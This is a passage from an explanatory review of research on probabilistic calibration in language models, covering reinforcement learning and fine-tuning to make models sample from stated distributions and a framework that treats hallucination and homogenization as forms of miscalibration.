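If the target is 70% heads and 90% of the other samples are heads, another head gets a reward of −0.4 and a tail gets +0.4. A single score for the whole group would teach the model nothing, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, which would leave zero for every sample.

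Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt stated 0.005. Training lowered this to 0.041, which is much closer but still about eight times the stated value.

### Fine-tuning on random numbers

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues showed in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026) that ordinary supervised training can also teach models to sample. They fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and variance. The training set covered 24 families of distributions, with 1,988 combinations of family and parameter values. They used another 12 families only for testing.

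They compared two kinds of training target. *Soft* targets give the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the answers 12, 15 and 20 should have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each digit is a token. The target for the first digit is 50% on 1 and 50% on 2. After a 1, the target for the next digit is 40% on 2 and 60% on 5. *Hard* targets are numbers sampled from the distribution, and the model learns to predict them with ordinary log loss. Both methods therefore train on likelihood, using data with the right frequencies. The two methods performed about equally well, but hard targets needed about ten times as many training steps.

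Baldelli and colleagues tested each model by drawing 1,000 numbers for each prompt, sorting them and measuring their average distance from the corresponding points of the target distribution. They divided this by the width of the target's central 90% range to make different distributions comparable. Fine-tuning typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four, including on the held-out families. One of these was a mixture of four Gaussians, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The measure is sensitive to outliers, and one sample of about 10³¹ from the original GPT-OSS-20B ruined its score on a prompt. But a separate comparison of next-token probabilities also showed a large improvement.

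The training also affected prompts that did not mention numbers or distributions, such as requests for a random city or animal. The table shows how many of 100 answers were distinct, on average, and a combined score on five small tests of general ability:

| Model | Distinct answers: original | Soft | Hard | General score: original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9% | 49.1% | 35.9% | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
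| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8% | 40.1% | 30.0% | 0.716 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2% | 73.0% | 77.1% | 0.463 | 0.332 | 0.389 |

Variety increased significantly in eight of the 12 models and fell in three. This is weaker evidence of calibration than the results on numbers, because a request for a random city does not specify whether large cities should come up more often. Greater variety also did not always make answers more useful. On NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both different and good, both methods improved the scores of eight models. However, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with soft targets, even though its answers became more distinct.

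The clearest decline was in arithmetic reasoning, where scores on school mathematics problems fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage models from working through problems. The models' perplexity on ordinary text mostly stayed the same or improved, so held-out likelihood alone would not have revealed this decline. The researchers also point out that a random number generator is exact and takes less computation when someone can write the distribution down, so their method is mainly useful when the possible answers are hard to list.

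### Hallucination and sameness as miscalibration

In November 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argued that many familiar faults of language models are forms of miscalibration. They distinguish four kinds, which can overlap:

| Kind | What should be calibrated | What it should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
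| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution stated in the prompt | Choosing 7 too often as a random number |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | Stating a falsehood with confidence |
| Distributional | The range of valid outputs | A reference distribution | Telling stories full of the same clichés |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability | Its actual success | Spending nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

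Hu and colleagues recommend asking, for any failure, which distribution the model produces and which one it should produce. They also want developers to report calibration alongside accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included calibration curves in 2023, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the later reports they surveyed from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers.

Hu and colleagues argue that all four kinds reflect an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, in reply to the objection that the kinds have different causes and need different remedies. They add that separate remedies only patch the symptoms. This argument is stronger than their statement elsewhere that the framework is for diagnosis and does not identify a sole root cause. Jang and colleagues' results also count against a shared inability, because GPT-4o described the 70/30 distribution correctly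 but still could not sample from it. The fine-tuning study gives some support for a link between the probabilistic and distributional kinds, since training on random numbers often increased variety elsewhere, but it did not test whether the models' confidence in facts improved.

Another objection is that better models will solve the problem without special effort. In response, Hu and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues, who found that larger models accumulate errors at about the same rate as smaller ones. That holds for Wikipedia and stories, but on code the calibration error fell markedly as model size increased.

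They also discuss whether perfect calibration is desirable, since users often want a single confident answer. They argue that designers still need reliable confidence estimates to decide when a system should give one answer, offer several or ask a person to check. This argument is persuasive for factual questions, where confidence can be checked against accuracy.

Calibration is less clearly defined for stories, because someone has to choose the reference distribution. If that distribution is existing human writing, a calibrated model would reproduce its clichés at their usual rate. For such tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend reporting diversity measures, such as the share of distinct phrases, but these do not show whether the frequencies match the reference distribution.

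Calibration would not eliminate hallucination either. A calibrated model that is 70% sure of each of its claims is wrong about 30% of them, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Kalai and Vempala argue that calibrated language models must hallucinate. But calibration would make the model's confidence a useful guide to which claims to check.
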